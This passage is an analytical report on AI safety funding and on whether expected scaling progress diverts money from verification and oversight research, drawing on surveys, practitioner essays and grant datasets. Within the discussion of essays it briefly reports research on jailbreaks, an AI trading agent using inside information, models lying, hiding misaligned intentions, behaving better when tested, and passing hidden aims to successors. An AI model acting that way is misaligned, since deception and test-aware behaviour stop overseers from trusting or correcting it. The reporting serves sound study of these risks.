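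But none of the four key findings that Sacher and colleagues list is about reliability. If a model proposes a thousand theories and one deserves a Nobel Prize, it has made a Nobel-level discovery, provided that scientists can pick out the right theory. Its failure rate is still 99.9 percent, which would make an agent that books flights useless. An Anthropic employee could therefore, without contradiction, expect the discovery by 2030 and doubt that hallucinations will be rare by then.

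The survey also bears on the certainty trough, MacKenzie's idea that users of a technology are more confident in it than the people who produce it. The producers in the survey were far more optimistic than the public, which counts against the simplest version of the idea. But the two groups only roughly match MacKenzie's producers and users, since most US adults neither work for product companies nor fund research, and an AI company's staff presumably includes many people who have never trained a model. People who expect rapid progress are also more likely to take a job at an AI company, and working there gives them a financial interest in being right.

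Experts outside a single company are optimistic too. Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed AI experts and US adults in 2024 and found the experts far more positive about AI's potential. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that 84 percent of experts and 44 percent of the public were positive about AI's effect on medical care. For jobs, the figures were 73 percent and 23 percent. Yet in Pew's surveys both groups worried that government oversight would be too lax. Regulation is different from oversight research, but the experts' enthusiasm for AI didn't stop them from wanting it overseen. This fits the argument that more capable AI makes checking more valuable, although the result could also arise if the optimists and the worriers were different people within the same group.

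### Developers who use AI and distrust it

Software developers discover quickly whether AI output works, because they can see whether the program runs correctly. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys developers every year. Its *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports that use of AI tools was rising while trust in them was falling. The survey drew 49,009 responses from 166 countries in May and June 2025, according to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026). Of respondents, 84 percent used AI tools or planned to, up from 76 percent a year earlier, and 47 percent used them every day. ITPro's *84% of software developers are now using AI* reports that the share who didn't trust the accuracy of AI output rose from 31 to 46 percent over the same year.

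Distrust could have grown even if the tools did not get worse. People who had just started using them may have been more sceptical than early enthusiasts, and experienced users may have moved on to harder tasks, where mistakes are more common and take longer to find. ADTmag describes the typical complaint as code that looks plausible and compiles but still wastes time. Subtle failures like this can take a developer an afternoon to deal with, compared with a few seconds for an obvious one.

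People can also distrust today's tools and still believe that reliability problems will be solved anyway. Ramp's engineers, for example, distrust the current model enough to build supports around it, but have faith in the next one. Surveys therefore need to ask about the future to identify people who hold this belief.

Stack Overflow asked developers to imagine AI that could carry out tasks on their behalf. ITPro reports that 75.3 percent would still turn to a colleague because they don't trust AI answers, and that 61.7 percent had ethical or security concerns about AI-generated code. The first figure probably counts people who would consult a colleague when they doubted an answer, since only 46 percent said elsewhere in the survey that they distrust AI in general. If so, most developers expect to doubt some answers even when AI is much more capable, and so expect some demand for checking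 to remain. But they may expect colleagues to do the checking, in which case the result is little evidence of demand for research on verification tools.

Trust is also a poor guide to how much checking people do. A developer may distrust a piece of code but release it unread to meet a deadline, or trust it but still run every test because the employer insists. Researchers would learn more by asking developers about the last ten pieces of AI-written code they put into use: how many they read in full, how many they tested, and how many neither they nor a colleague examined. The answers would show whether checking keeps up with the volume of AI output.

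Our World in Data notes that the respondents aren't a random sample of developers, because frequent visitors to Stack Overflow are more likely to see the survey. People may visit a site where humans answer programming questions partly because they distrust AI's answers. The 2026 edition also changed the question about AI use from whether people use AI tools in their development process to whether they use AI tools or agents in their job, so a change in reported use after 2025 may partly reflect the new wording.

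### A question that would connect belief to money

None of these surveys sampled funders. Academics' views on whether scale will fix hallucinations can affect funding decisions because funders ask academics to review applications, but academics don't control foundations' budgets. People's stated priorities can also differ from what they do. In the NLP survey, 82 percent wanted researchers to draw more on neighbouring disciplines. Michael and colleagues wondered why more of that work wasn't already happening, and suggested that perhaps few people know how to get useful results from it.

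Michael and colleagues asked the same people whether scaling would be sufficient and whether the field focused too much on scale, which comes close to linking a belief to a view about where effort should go. They list the twenty strongest correlations between answers in different parts of the survey, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. The weakest has a strength of 0.28. The pair about scaling isn't on the list, so its correlation can be no stronger than 0.28. Lopsided answers tend to weaken a correlation, and only 17 percent agreed that scaling would be enough. Still, many people who rejected that claim must have disagreed with each other about whether the field focused too much on scale.

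A survey of programme officers, grant reviewers and board members could test the connection directly with four questions:

> Today's best model makes a false statement in 10 of every 100 answers on a fixed test, which lets a model decline at most 5 percent of the questions. (a) How likely is it that a model on sale by the end of 2029 will make a false statement in fewer than 1 of every 100 answers if governments and charities fund no further research on the problem? (b) How likely is it if they spend another $50 million on such research? (c) How do you think most of your colleagues would answer (a)? (d) How would you divide $10 million between research on checking AI output, research on supervising AI and other AI safety work?

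The date replaces "soon", the error rate replaces "solved", and the limit on declining stops a model from passing by refusing to answer. The answer to question (a) is p. The difference between the answers to (b) and (a) is the effect the respondent expects funding to have, and (c) measures perceived consensus.

Comparing people's answers to (a) and (d) would not show that the belief affects funding. A career in verification, for example, may lead someone both to doubt that reliability problems will be solved anyway and to favour verification grants. To test whether the belief has an effect, the researchers could collect two real forecasts, one putting the chance in (a) at 20 percent and the other at 80 percent, and show each respondent one of them at random before asking (d). Suppose respondents who see the 20 percent forecast give an average of $4 million to verification research. If those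 who see the 80 percent forecast give $2 million, the belief reduces funding. If they also give $4 million, the belief has no visible effect on the amount, and if they give $5 million, optimism about AI makes them value verification more. Respondents would learn afterwards that the other forecast existed.

Dividing a hypothetical budget is easier than refusing a real applicant, so survey answers may not match actual funding decisions. A foundation could get better evidence by having its reviewers write down whether they expect the problem in each application to be solved anyway before they score it, and then comparing those answers with the awards.

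## What practitioners argue in forums, essays and interviews

Essays, forum posts and interviews, unlike surveys of researchers, often include the reasoning that might connect someone's optimism about AI to their decisions about research funding.

### The argument from scale

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning, concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods able to use more and more computation have outperformed other methods "by a large margin". Chess researchers spent years encoding human understanding of the game, but the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. The same happened in Go 20 years later. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems that used expert knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

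Sutton thinks researchers keep making the mistake of building in human knowledge because it always helps at first. Computation gets much cheaper in slightly more time than a typical research project takes, so a workaround for weak computers becomes obsolete soon after it is finished. A funder could easily apply this argument to reliability. If a hand-built hallucination checker is like a hand-built chess strategy, a grant for it would bring a small, temporary gain.

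But Sutton's essay is about making systems capable, and it gives no advice on checking them. In its main examples, such as Kasparov's defeat at chess, success was easy to recognise without further research. Cheap computation also wasn't enough, because researchers first had to develop search and learning methods that could use it. Within verification research, the lesson may therefore favour automated proof search, which improves with more computation, over checkers with thousands of handwritten rules.

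*The Scaling Hypothesis* (Gwern, 2020), an essay about OpenAI's language model GPT-3, bears more directly on reliability. GPT-3 was 117 times larger than its predecessor and could pick up new tasks from a few examples, although nobody had designed it to. Gwern calls such gains the "blessings of scale" and counts robustness among them. Gwern suggests that small networks rely on shortcuts, such as memorising sums. With enough examples, memorising every sum takes up more of the network than learning to add, so training favours a network that can add, which also gets new sums right. Gwern reports a similar pattern in video games, where agents trained on hundreds of levels got worse at other levels, but agents trained on thousands began to cope with new ones.

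If Gwern is right, an error can seem hard to fix until shortly before it disappears, so a funder can't conclude that large models will have it just because it persists in small ones. But the mechanism only works when there is a rule for the network to learn, and facts like strangers' birthdays don't follow one.

Scale also works less well against people who are trying to cause errors. In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, the safety researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso quotes a study of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Without explicit safety training, larger models were not consistently more robust. The gains from scale depended on training designed to make models robust. Larger models learned more efficiently from examples of attacks, but attackers' gains outpaced the defence in every model studied, though the researchers thought defenders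 might gain the advantage in the long run. Garriga-Alonso, an optimist, calls the evidence "basically a wash".

### Problems that companies have reasons to fix

Some practitioners argue that donors should leave a problem alone if solving it would make a company money, because companies have more engineers and more data on failures than any foundation, and they lose customers when their products fail. Garriga-Alonso applies this to computer security, arguing that once a company has moved to safer software, the remaining serious weaknesses would be in a few components that everyone depends on. Those would attract plenty of defenders, and "Google will pay for it". Some optimists add that it doesn't matter if companies neglect a problem today, because they will spend heavily once it becomes obvious.

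Some problems never become obvious to the customer. Michael Parekh (2026), in *Coding has a Compiler. Coworking has None*, argues that AI coding work checks itself, while buyers of AI for other office work can't measure what they are getting. Suppose one tool for summarising contracts misses an important clause in 1 contract in 50, and a more expensive one misses it in 1 in 500. A buyer who reads only the summaries sees no difference and will probably choose the cheaper tool.

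Expert customers can have the same difficulty. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) gives the example of a tool that the health-records company Epic sold to hospitals for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Somebody had to compare its alerts with what happened to patients to discover this.

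Customers may also be satisfied long before a system is safe enough for everyone else. Stuart Russell, a professor of AI, thinks safe AI is possible but won't arrive without regulation, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. He thinks companies would need to make their systems "millions of times safer" to reduce the risk to levels people accept from nuclear reactors.

The commercial argument is therefore strongest for mistakes that customers notice quickly and can trace to the product, such as an invented discount fare. It is a poor reason to refuse a grant for measuring errors that customers can't see, because those measurements may give companies a reason to act.

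### Leaving the research to AI

Much of the argument about automating research concerns alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, even when no one is monitoring them. Alignment overlaps with reliability, but a fully aligned model can still make factual errors.

Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, argued in an earlier interview with 80,000 Hours that for many tasks, including alignment research, it is easier to evaluate work than to produce it. This is the central argument for automating alignment research. Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), in the *Superalignment* chapter of *Situational Awareness*, gives the example of a research paper, which takes months to write but only a couple of hours to judge. If that holds generally, a few human experts could supervise a great deal of research done by AI.

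Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, argues that people need a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. They don't need to work out for themselves how to align a superintelligence, an AI far smarter than they are. Experts could still read and understand the work of a model at their own level. Leike reports that Anthropic's Claude models were already writing almost all of the team's research code and had passed its interview on research brainstorming. In an informal poll, alignment managers said they would give up 10 to 25 percent of their staff to keep their AI tools. That is a large gain, though it also means they valued most of their staff more than the tools.

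Aschenbrenner admits that evaluation isn't always easy. Catching fraud in a paper may take much longer than a couple of hours, and GPT-2 and GPT-3 couldn't reliably detect bad behaviour by GPT-4. Leike concedes that Anthropic made little progress on hard, fuzzy tasks despite focusing its oversight research on them for much of 2025, but he answers that many areas of alignment research have scores. For example, researchers can have a weak model supervise a strong one and measure how much of the gap in ability the strong model makes up.

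A reader commenting on Leike's essay argues that human science corrects itself partly because separate groups make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model tend to make the same ones. Bowkis and colleagues share this worry. Shared mistakes weaken one of Leike's proposed safeguards, which is to have models replicate the most interesting results many times, because each replication by the same model may repeat the same error. The reader adds that research involves judgement calls throughout, from how to structure code to which patterns in the data deserve attention, so nobody can separate out the fuzzy parts for a person to check.

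Later tests of AI systems as researchers gave mixed results. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified answers and on open-ended ones. They asked leading AI agents to do open-ended research, and expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the papers. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Models Lag on Judgment-Heavy Tasks* (2026) summarises a news report on tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. METR found exponential progress on some tasks, but when it asked models to design new AI evaluations, its researchers considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

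METR's result is particularly relevant to funders. The agents that Chen and colleagues built worked only on failures that already had public tests. If agents can improve models against a test but can't yet write a useful one, human test designers become more valuable, because agents can start using each new test immediately. Newer models may change this, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluations regularly.

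### The exchange over *Situational Awareness*

Leopold Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI smarter than people. In the alignment chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he was "incredibly bullish" that the technical problem could be solved. One reason was that training often generalises well. For instance, rating a model's answers in English also improves its behaviour in French. The plan was to align systems somewhat smarter than people and then have millions of them do the remaining research. Aschenbrenner called this muddling through and admitted that it was "in some sense a terrible plan".

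In *Response to Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness*, which readers discussed on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, Rob Bensinger objects that Aschenbrenner's plan needs rapid breakthroughs in a field that has progressed slowly. As evidence, he wrote that forecasters had been surprised by how slowly "safety/robustness/etc." had progressed and by how fast capabilities had. When a LessWrong reader asked for the predictions, Bensinger confirmed that they came from a single contest. Of the benchmarks in that contest, only one, which tested robustness, showed slower progress than forecast.

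One benchmark provides some evidence about robustness but very little about safety research as a whole. The claim was broader in the forum post than in the contest, and it became clear how narrow the original result was only after a reader asked a question.

In this dispute, Aschenbrenner had more faith than Bensinger in a technical solution to alignment and also asked for more technical research. Aschenbrenner complained that only a few dozen serious researchers were working on the problem and wanted a much larger effort. Bensinger was pessimistic about alignment research and, instead of calling for much more of it, wanted governments to halt the development of AI smarter than people. One participant in the discussion thought alignment researchers had mainly helped AI arrive sooner.

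Another reader pointed out that Aschenbrenner had founded an investment firm focused on artificial general intelligence and asked whether that might influence the essay. It might, since such a firm benefits if people expect powerful AI to arrive soon and remain under control. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later review of the essay's forecasts, finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. It also concludes that research on deceptive AI behaviour has weakened the case for Aschenbrenner's optimism about safety.

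### Whether alignment now looks solvable

John Wentworth estimated in *Alignment By Default* (2020) that ordinary AI development had about a 10 percent chance of producing aligned systems. Some researchers have since become much more confident. Transformer reports that Garriga-Alonso left a job in AI safety in December 2025 because there was "no point" in more speculative alignment work. It also reports that ARIA's David Dalrymple estimates a 5–8 percent risk of human extinction from AI even with no further progress on alignment, down from an earlier estimate of 40–50 percent.

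Garriga-Alonso argues that models misbehave mostly when their instructions suggest they should. In one experiment, an AI trading agent under pressure from its managers bought shares on inside information. When researchers changed the instructions to strongly discourage or encourage this, the misconduct rate went to nearly 0 or nearly 100 percent. In another study, researchers trained a model against a lie detector that read its internal activity, and lying fell from 25 to 5 percent. Garriga-Alonso also thinks developers can use each aligned model to help align a slightly more capable successor.

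Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment, agrees in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current models are pretty well aligned, but he doubts that this tells us much about later models. The misaligned models that researchers have found so far were easy to catch because they wrote their bad intentions into their reasoning. Catching them reveals little about models that hide their intentions. A model that hid its aims could also pass them on when it helped to build its successor. The chain that Garriga-Alonso relies on would then preserve the problem.

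In early 2024, Hubinger gave a 5 to 10 percent chance that pretraining alone would produce catastrophic misalignment, and has since lowered it to between 1 and 5 percent in light of reassuring evidence. Hubinger was more worried about training on long real-world tasks, such as running a business, because it may reward a model for acquiring money and power. Hubinger put that risk at 20 to 25 percent in 2024, and thinks developers have done too little of this training to learn much about the danger.

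Hubinger supports automating alignment research but gives several reasons for people to work on the hard problems now. Automation will be gradual, so people will probably still be doing much of the work when those problems arrive. They also can't give useful feedback to an automated researcher on problems they haven't studied themselves. Part of the research, building models with deliberate flaws, can also show whether the hard problems are real, and Hubinger thinks such evidence is important for persuading others to invest.

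In an essay published about two months after Hubinger's, Leike is more optimistic about much the same evidence. Anthropic measures alignment by having one AI system try to tempt a model into misbehaving, for example by having it act as a shopping assistant on the dark web, while another judges the result. Anthropic's models improved considerably on this measure within six months of 2025. Leike calls the method "very imperfect", partly because models may behave better when they recognise a test. But when Anthropic removed training data that had made one model more aware of tests, the model became less aware of them and better behaved.

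These improvements don't support the belief that reliability problems will be solved anyway, because Anthropic's researchers produced them with new training data and other targeted changes. Garriga-Alonso partly acknowledged this in a reply to Hubinger, crediting Anthropic's alignment researchers with much of the progress and telling them to continue, but thought that "the rest of us should go do something else". This amounts to a claim that the research already funded by companies is enough. It is also the clearest case in these exchanges of optimism moving effort away from safety research, though it involved one person's career and not a grant.

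| Writer | Expectation | Where effort should go |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | AI will do most of the later alignment research | Many more researchers and a large share of companies' computing power |
| Bensinger | Alignment research is unlikely to succeed in time | An international halt |
| Garriga-Alonso | Current tools will probably be enough | Obvious alignment work continues, while others turn to problems such as animal suffering and bioterrorism |
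| Hubinger | The hard problems are still to come | Oversight, interpretability (reading models' internal workings) and automation aimed at the hard problems |
| Leike | The problem increasingly looks solvable | Continued alignment work, with more of it automated |
| Kapoor and colleagues | Rapid progress, with weaker results on open-ended tasks | Many kinds of defence, above all society's ability to withstand harm |

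Leike and Aschenbrenner are both optimistic that the problem can be solved, and both want the work to continue or grow. Thinking the problem solvable therefore doesn't imply a high estimate of p, the chance that it will be solved anyway. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, told Transformer that basic oversight methods had worked better than expected. Greenblatt has also written that the risk is "very elastic to how much people try". If so, a reassuring forecast could turn out wrong because it led people to try less.

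Even an easy problem can take a lot of work. Hubinger uses interpretability researcher Chris Olah's scale of difficulty, which runs from trivial through the steam engine and the Apollo programme to P versus NP, a famous problem in mathematics. *How hard a problem is alignment?* estimates that making steam engines safe took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years. Most of that was checking by boiler inspectors, which the essay puts at 10,000 to 20,000 person-years. Even that looks low, since its figure of at least 500 inspectors over 45 years comes to 22,500.

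### How to study these arguments systematically

No researcher appears to have published a study that systematically codes forum posts or engineer interviews for the belief that reliability problems will be solved by default, so it is hard to know how common the views in these essays are. A commenter in the Aschenbrenner discussion cites a survey that asked alignment researchers whether their field was on track to solve alignment before artificial general intelligence arrived. The most common answer was "somewhat disagree".

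A few prolific writers account for much of the debate, and people who expect a problem to be solved anyway have little reason to write about it. Company leaders have a financial interest in confidence about their products. Garriga-Alonso points out that safety researchers have the opposite interest, because their jobs are more secure when the problem looks bigger.

A sound study would sample people instead of posts. Researchers could draw 300 authors at random from several forums and take one relevant post from each. They could also interview 100 engineers chosen from staff lists or conference registers, including people who never post. They would need separate groups for people who train models, people who build products on them and people who award grants. Sampling the same groups before and after a major model release would show whether opinions change after the release.

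For each text, coders would record which problem the author discusses, whether the author expects scale, customers or future AI to solve it, and any date or error rate given. They would also record the author's employer and investments, what the author wants done with research money, and whether the author counts companies' own safety research as part of what will happen anyway. A coder who only searched for the word "solvable" would count Leike among those who think the problem will be solved anyway, although Leike says the work has to continue.

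Two people should code every text independently, without seeing the author's name, and report how far their agreement exceeds chance. Suppose each finds the belief in 10 percent of texts and they agree on 90 percent of texts. Two people who each marked 10 percent of texts at random would agree on about 82 percent. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, would be (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. With a kappa that low, the coders would need clearer definitions before anyone relied on their count.

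The interviews should ask about decisions as well as opinions. An engineer could describe the last reliability project their team dropped or postponed, explain why, and say whether the next model fixed the problem. A programme officer could do the same for the last application they turned down.

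## What grant records show

A public dataset released in July 2026 can be used to look for a shift of money away from research on checking and supervising AI. It covers the history of AI safety from 2005 to June 2026. Its compiler sorted 323 events, such as new institutes, papers and grants, into 18 directions. The dataset includes 79 itemized grants totaling $763.6 million.

| Direction | Itemized grants | Share |
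|---|---|---|
| Field-building (training, fellowships, institutions, regranting) | $326.1 million | 43% |
| Evaluations | $96.7 million | 13% |
| Interpretability | $1.04 million | 0.1% |
| All other directions, including governance, robustness and oversight | $256.2 million | 34% |
| No single direction | $83.6 million | 11% |

Nearly all of the money for evaluations, the category closest to verification research, dates from 2024 and 2025.

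The dataset charts funding for robustness and oversight but gives no total for either. Its list of government programmes does give a rough minimum for robustness. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) put $20 million into a programme on safe learning systems, and the US defence research agency put $10 million into defending AI against deceptive inputs. Together these make up about 4 percent of all itemized grants. The NSF programme was based on the observation that a fixed set of test questions gives little assurance about conditions nobody has seen before. For oversight, the dataset shows only that funding outpaced the number of papers. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, the largest entry for verification by proof, accounts for $74 million, or almost 10 percent of the itemized total.

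Philanthropic funders gave $415.4 million of the itemized money (54 percent), governments $339.0 million (44 percent) and one industry fund $9.2 million (1 percent). Philanthropic funders provided almost all of the itemized money until 2023, when several governments began funding AI safety within about two years of each other.

### Four ways of counting the money

The compiler counts money in four ways, including itemized grants and some donors' annual totals, and never adds the results together. For Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, itemized grants come to $176.8 million and annual totals come to about $304.5 million. Adding the two figures would count many of the same dollars twice.

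Venture capital is separate because investors expect a profit. The dataset lists $268.5 million invested in five companies: Protect AI ($108.5 million), HiddenLayer and Goodfire ($50 million each), Gray Swan ($40 million) and Lakera ($20 million). Goodfire works on interpretability and the others mostly sell security and testing, so none of this is clearly investment in verification by proof. The investments suggest that some investors expect customers to pay for protection. A donor who shares that expectation might leave security testing to the market, even while total spending on it rises.

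The last category contains pledges, organisations' budgets and rough estimates for the whole field. The FTX Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, shows why these need to be separate. It announced about $160 million at its launch in 2022 and had paid named AI safety recipients $18.7 million when the exchange collapsed that November. Counting the pledge would have greatly overstated that year's funding for safety research.

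### Checking the large items

Some entries described as itemized grants are really annual totals. The dataset lists $144.0 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which is financed mainly by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and six yearly totals account for all of it. SFF recommended 88 grants in 2025 alone, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), while the whole dataset has only 79. A year of SFF's grants covers many kinds of work, but at least $60 million of its money must be labeled with a single direction, because only $83.6 million in the dataset is not.

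The dataset's yearly totals for SFF don't match SFF's own figures. The dataset has $42.3 million for 2023 and $24.0 million for 2024, while Manifund quotes $33 million and $41 million from SFF's homepage. Funding therefore fell between those years according to the dataset but rose according to SFF's figures. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* classified recipients by their websites and found that 86 percent of the year's money went to AI. On that estimate, about $5 million of SFF's 2025 total was for other causes.

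The government figures mix money spent with money announced. Four programme budgets, from Britain's original AI taskforce, ARIA, Canada and Australia, account for about $255 million, a third of all the itemized money. Canada's budget covers five years and Australia's covers four. Britain's total also includes some money from companies and donors, because it counts the Alignment Project, a pooled fund run by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the pool at £27 million, of which £5.6 million came from OpenAI, and lists Anthropic, Microsoft and several charities as other backers.

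The dataset appears to miss most of what its largest philanthropic funder, Open Philanthropy, paid for evaluations. It records $1.5 million. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, written in October 2024, sorted the technical grants in the funder's database by topic, usually based on their titles. It found $28 million in technical grants that year, of which 68 percent, or about $19 million, went to evaluations and benchmarks. That is more than twelve times the dataset's figure.

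The interpretability total, $1.04 million, is the least believable. By one count, three leading machine-learning conferences accepted 657 papers on interpretability from 2019 to 2026, more than on any other safety topic. That works out to about $1,600 a paper, which would hardly pay for a researcher's time. A single Open Philanthropy grant for interpretability, made to the research group EleutherAI in November 2023, was $2.6 million. Another, described on the funder's page *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group*, provided $737,000 over two years.

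Much of the missing money probably comes from grants with broader purposes. In 2022, Open Philanthropy funded a group of projects on deep learning, the kind of AI behind today's language models. It lists at least five interpretability researchers among the recipients, alongside others working on human feedback and on measuring risks. The award total is $14.5 million in *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) but $15.7 million in another version of the page. Without the amount for each recipient, nobody can tell how much of either total paid for interpretability.

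General support is even harder to divide by category. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announces funding for a research nonprofit that works on robustness, deception and formal safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. The funding will also help pay for workshops, fellowships and research on how to verify developers' safety claims. Classifying all of it as either field-building or robustness research would therefore misstate how much money goes to robustness.

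Company salaries and computing costs don't appear in grant records. Anthropic's own staff, for example, have published much of the best-known interpretability research. Only about 600 of the roughly 2,300 safety papers in the conference count had a verified link to a safety organisation or funder on the counters' list. The rest must have drawn largely on other sources, such as ordinary university budgets.

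Hallucination research often falls outside these datasets. The history dataset's compiler dropped truthfulness from the field-wide publication count because most papers on hallucination and factuality looked like ordinary language research. A university grant to reduce false statements in medical chatbots could therefore end without changing any AI safety total.

### Funding in November 2026

The money in the history dataset is already small compared with current giving. Manifund, which runs a platform for funding public projects, gives these estimates for AI safety:

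| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | $100 million |
| SFF | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
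| Five smaller funders | about $22 million | about $73 million |

The amounts for 2026 total about $1.85 billion, more than twice the sum of two decades of itemized grants in the history dataset. Some dollars are counted twice because funders give to one another, and several of the estimates are targets. Even so, total funding has clearly grown fast. Coefficient Giving's share of the total falls from 72 percent to 54 percent, although its giving more than doubles.

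*We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to a narrower portfolio of technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. Its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Coefficient Giving also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control even if their intentions are bad.

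Manifund notes that neither grant appears in Coefficient Giving's public database. Old entries also change. One fund's total for 2025 fell from $97 million to $85 million within two weeks in the autumn of 2026, probably because the funder redated or reclassified some grants. A researcher who downloaded the database in September would calculate different yearly shares from one who downloaded it in October.

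Schmidt Sciences, a foundation financed by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, gave about $10 million to 27 safety projects in 2025. Three more of its calls for proposals closed during 2026, on trustworthy AI, interpretability and systems of several AI agents, but it had named no winners by 1 November. The NSF now runs AI Forge with the US defence research agency. The programme pays universities to study interpretability, control, robustness and assurance, and its second round offers one-year awards of about $1.5 million.

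In Britain, the Alignment Project's first round awarded over £27 million in grants of up to £1 million. In October 2026 the government promised the AI Security Institute another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The money is part of a budget package and has not been spent yet. Some of it will presumably pay for evaluations, since the institute tests advanced models before release. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) presents the package as support for British AI firms as well as protection from threats. The chipmaker NVIDIA has also committed to donate computing time worth $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents, though the dollar value depends on NVIDIA's prices.

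The OpenAI Foundation is the hardest large funder to assess. It said in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for AI resilience, but had published no list of them by November. In September it was advertising for a director for a programme on formal methods, the mathematical techniques used for verification by proof. The advertisement has since gone, which could mean that the foundation filled the job or dropped the plan.

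Manifund also maintains Trace, a larger database that, as of November, covered $3.5 billion across more than 4,900 grants. It would be a better starting point than the history dataset for studying total funding. It has a serious weakness for measuring each research direction's share, because AI software assigned most of its cause labels and some funders' totals are guesses.

### Did the share fall?

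If the belief that reliability problems will be solved anyway affected funding, the share going to verification and oversight should have fallen as confidence in scaling rose. No one has measured that confidence every year with the same question, so it is uncertain when the rise happened. ChatGPT's release at the end of 2022 is a reasonable dividing line, because investment in large models and public excitement about them grew quickly afterwards. However, most of the researchers surveyed in 2022 and 2025 remained sceptical of scaling.

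The history dataset allows one rough calculation, with the division a year later because it groups 2022 and 2023 together:

| Period | All itemized grants | Evaluations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to the end of 2023 | $429 million | $0 | 0% |
| 2024 to June 2026 | $335 million | $97 million | 29% |

The zero can't be quite right. SFF, for example, gave $882,000 to the testing organisation Apollo Research in 2023. But small omissions make little difference, because the share would have stayed level only if about $124 million of the earlier money had been for evaluations.

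The share of money for evaluations either rose steeply or hardly changed, depending on how one grant is labeled, and it did not fall under either label. Britain announced its AI taskforce in 2023 with £100 million, or about $125 million at the dataset's exchange rate. The compiler labeled the taskforce as field-building, but it became the institute that now tests models before release. If its whole budget counts as evaluation, the earlier share becomes 29 percent and the rise disappears.

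Many of these evaluations also have little to do with reliability in the everyday sense. The industry-backed AI Safety Fund, for example, spent $9.2 million on biological, cyber and agent evaluations. Testing whether a model can help someone make a weapon becomes more useful as models improve, so a funder who was certain that hallucinations will disappear could still fund all of these evaluations.

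Grants from a single funder, Open Philanthropy, show a different result and are the best evidence in the grant records for the hypothesis. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* reports that the funder's technical grants other than evaluations fell from $62.1 million in 2022 to $43.4 million in 2023 and a projected $10.8 million in 2024. This category includes robustness, control and interpretability, and its projected 83 percent decline came while excitement about large models was growing.

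The fall was probably smaller than it looked in October 2024. Open Philanthropy later put its technical spending for that year at about $50 million. If none of the extra money went to evaluations, spending on other technical work was about $31 million, half the 2022 figure. The size of the fall also depends on the starting year, because large multi-year grants inflate the totals for some years. In 2017, one $30 million grant to OpenAI made up more than two thirds of Open Philanthropy's technical spending.

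In early 2025, the same funder issued a call for about $40 million of technical research in 21 areas, and Coefficient Giving's *TAIS RFP* (2025) says that it starred its favourites. The list reproduced in *Open Philanthropy Technical AI Safety RFP* has stars on four of the five topics under adversarial machine learning, including jailbreaks, tests of methods for controlling AI, and alternatives to current ways of training models against attacks. A funder that expected scale to solve robustness by default would have had little reason to favour so many of these topics. However, the stars show only what the funder wanted to support, and it had to choose from the proposals it received.

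Grants to Redwood Research show that an organization's funding can grow while its share of the total falls. In 2023, Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety and gave Redwood $5.3 million of that, or roughly 12 percent. Redwood's latest grant averages at least $35 million a year, more than six times the 2023 amount, but that is about 3.5 percent of the more than $1 billion in commitments expected for 2026.

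Oversight's share falls between 2023 and 2026 if only Redwood's control work counts as oversight, but rises to about 20 percent if Resolution's $160 million is added. The figures are only roughly comparable because the 2023 figure comes from grants in a database and the 2026 figure from commitments that may cover several years. Defining oversight first and giving dollar amounts alongside the percentages would make the comparison clearer.

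### Other explanations for the trends

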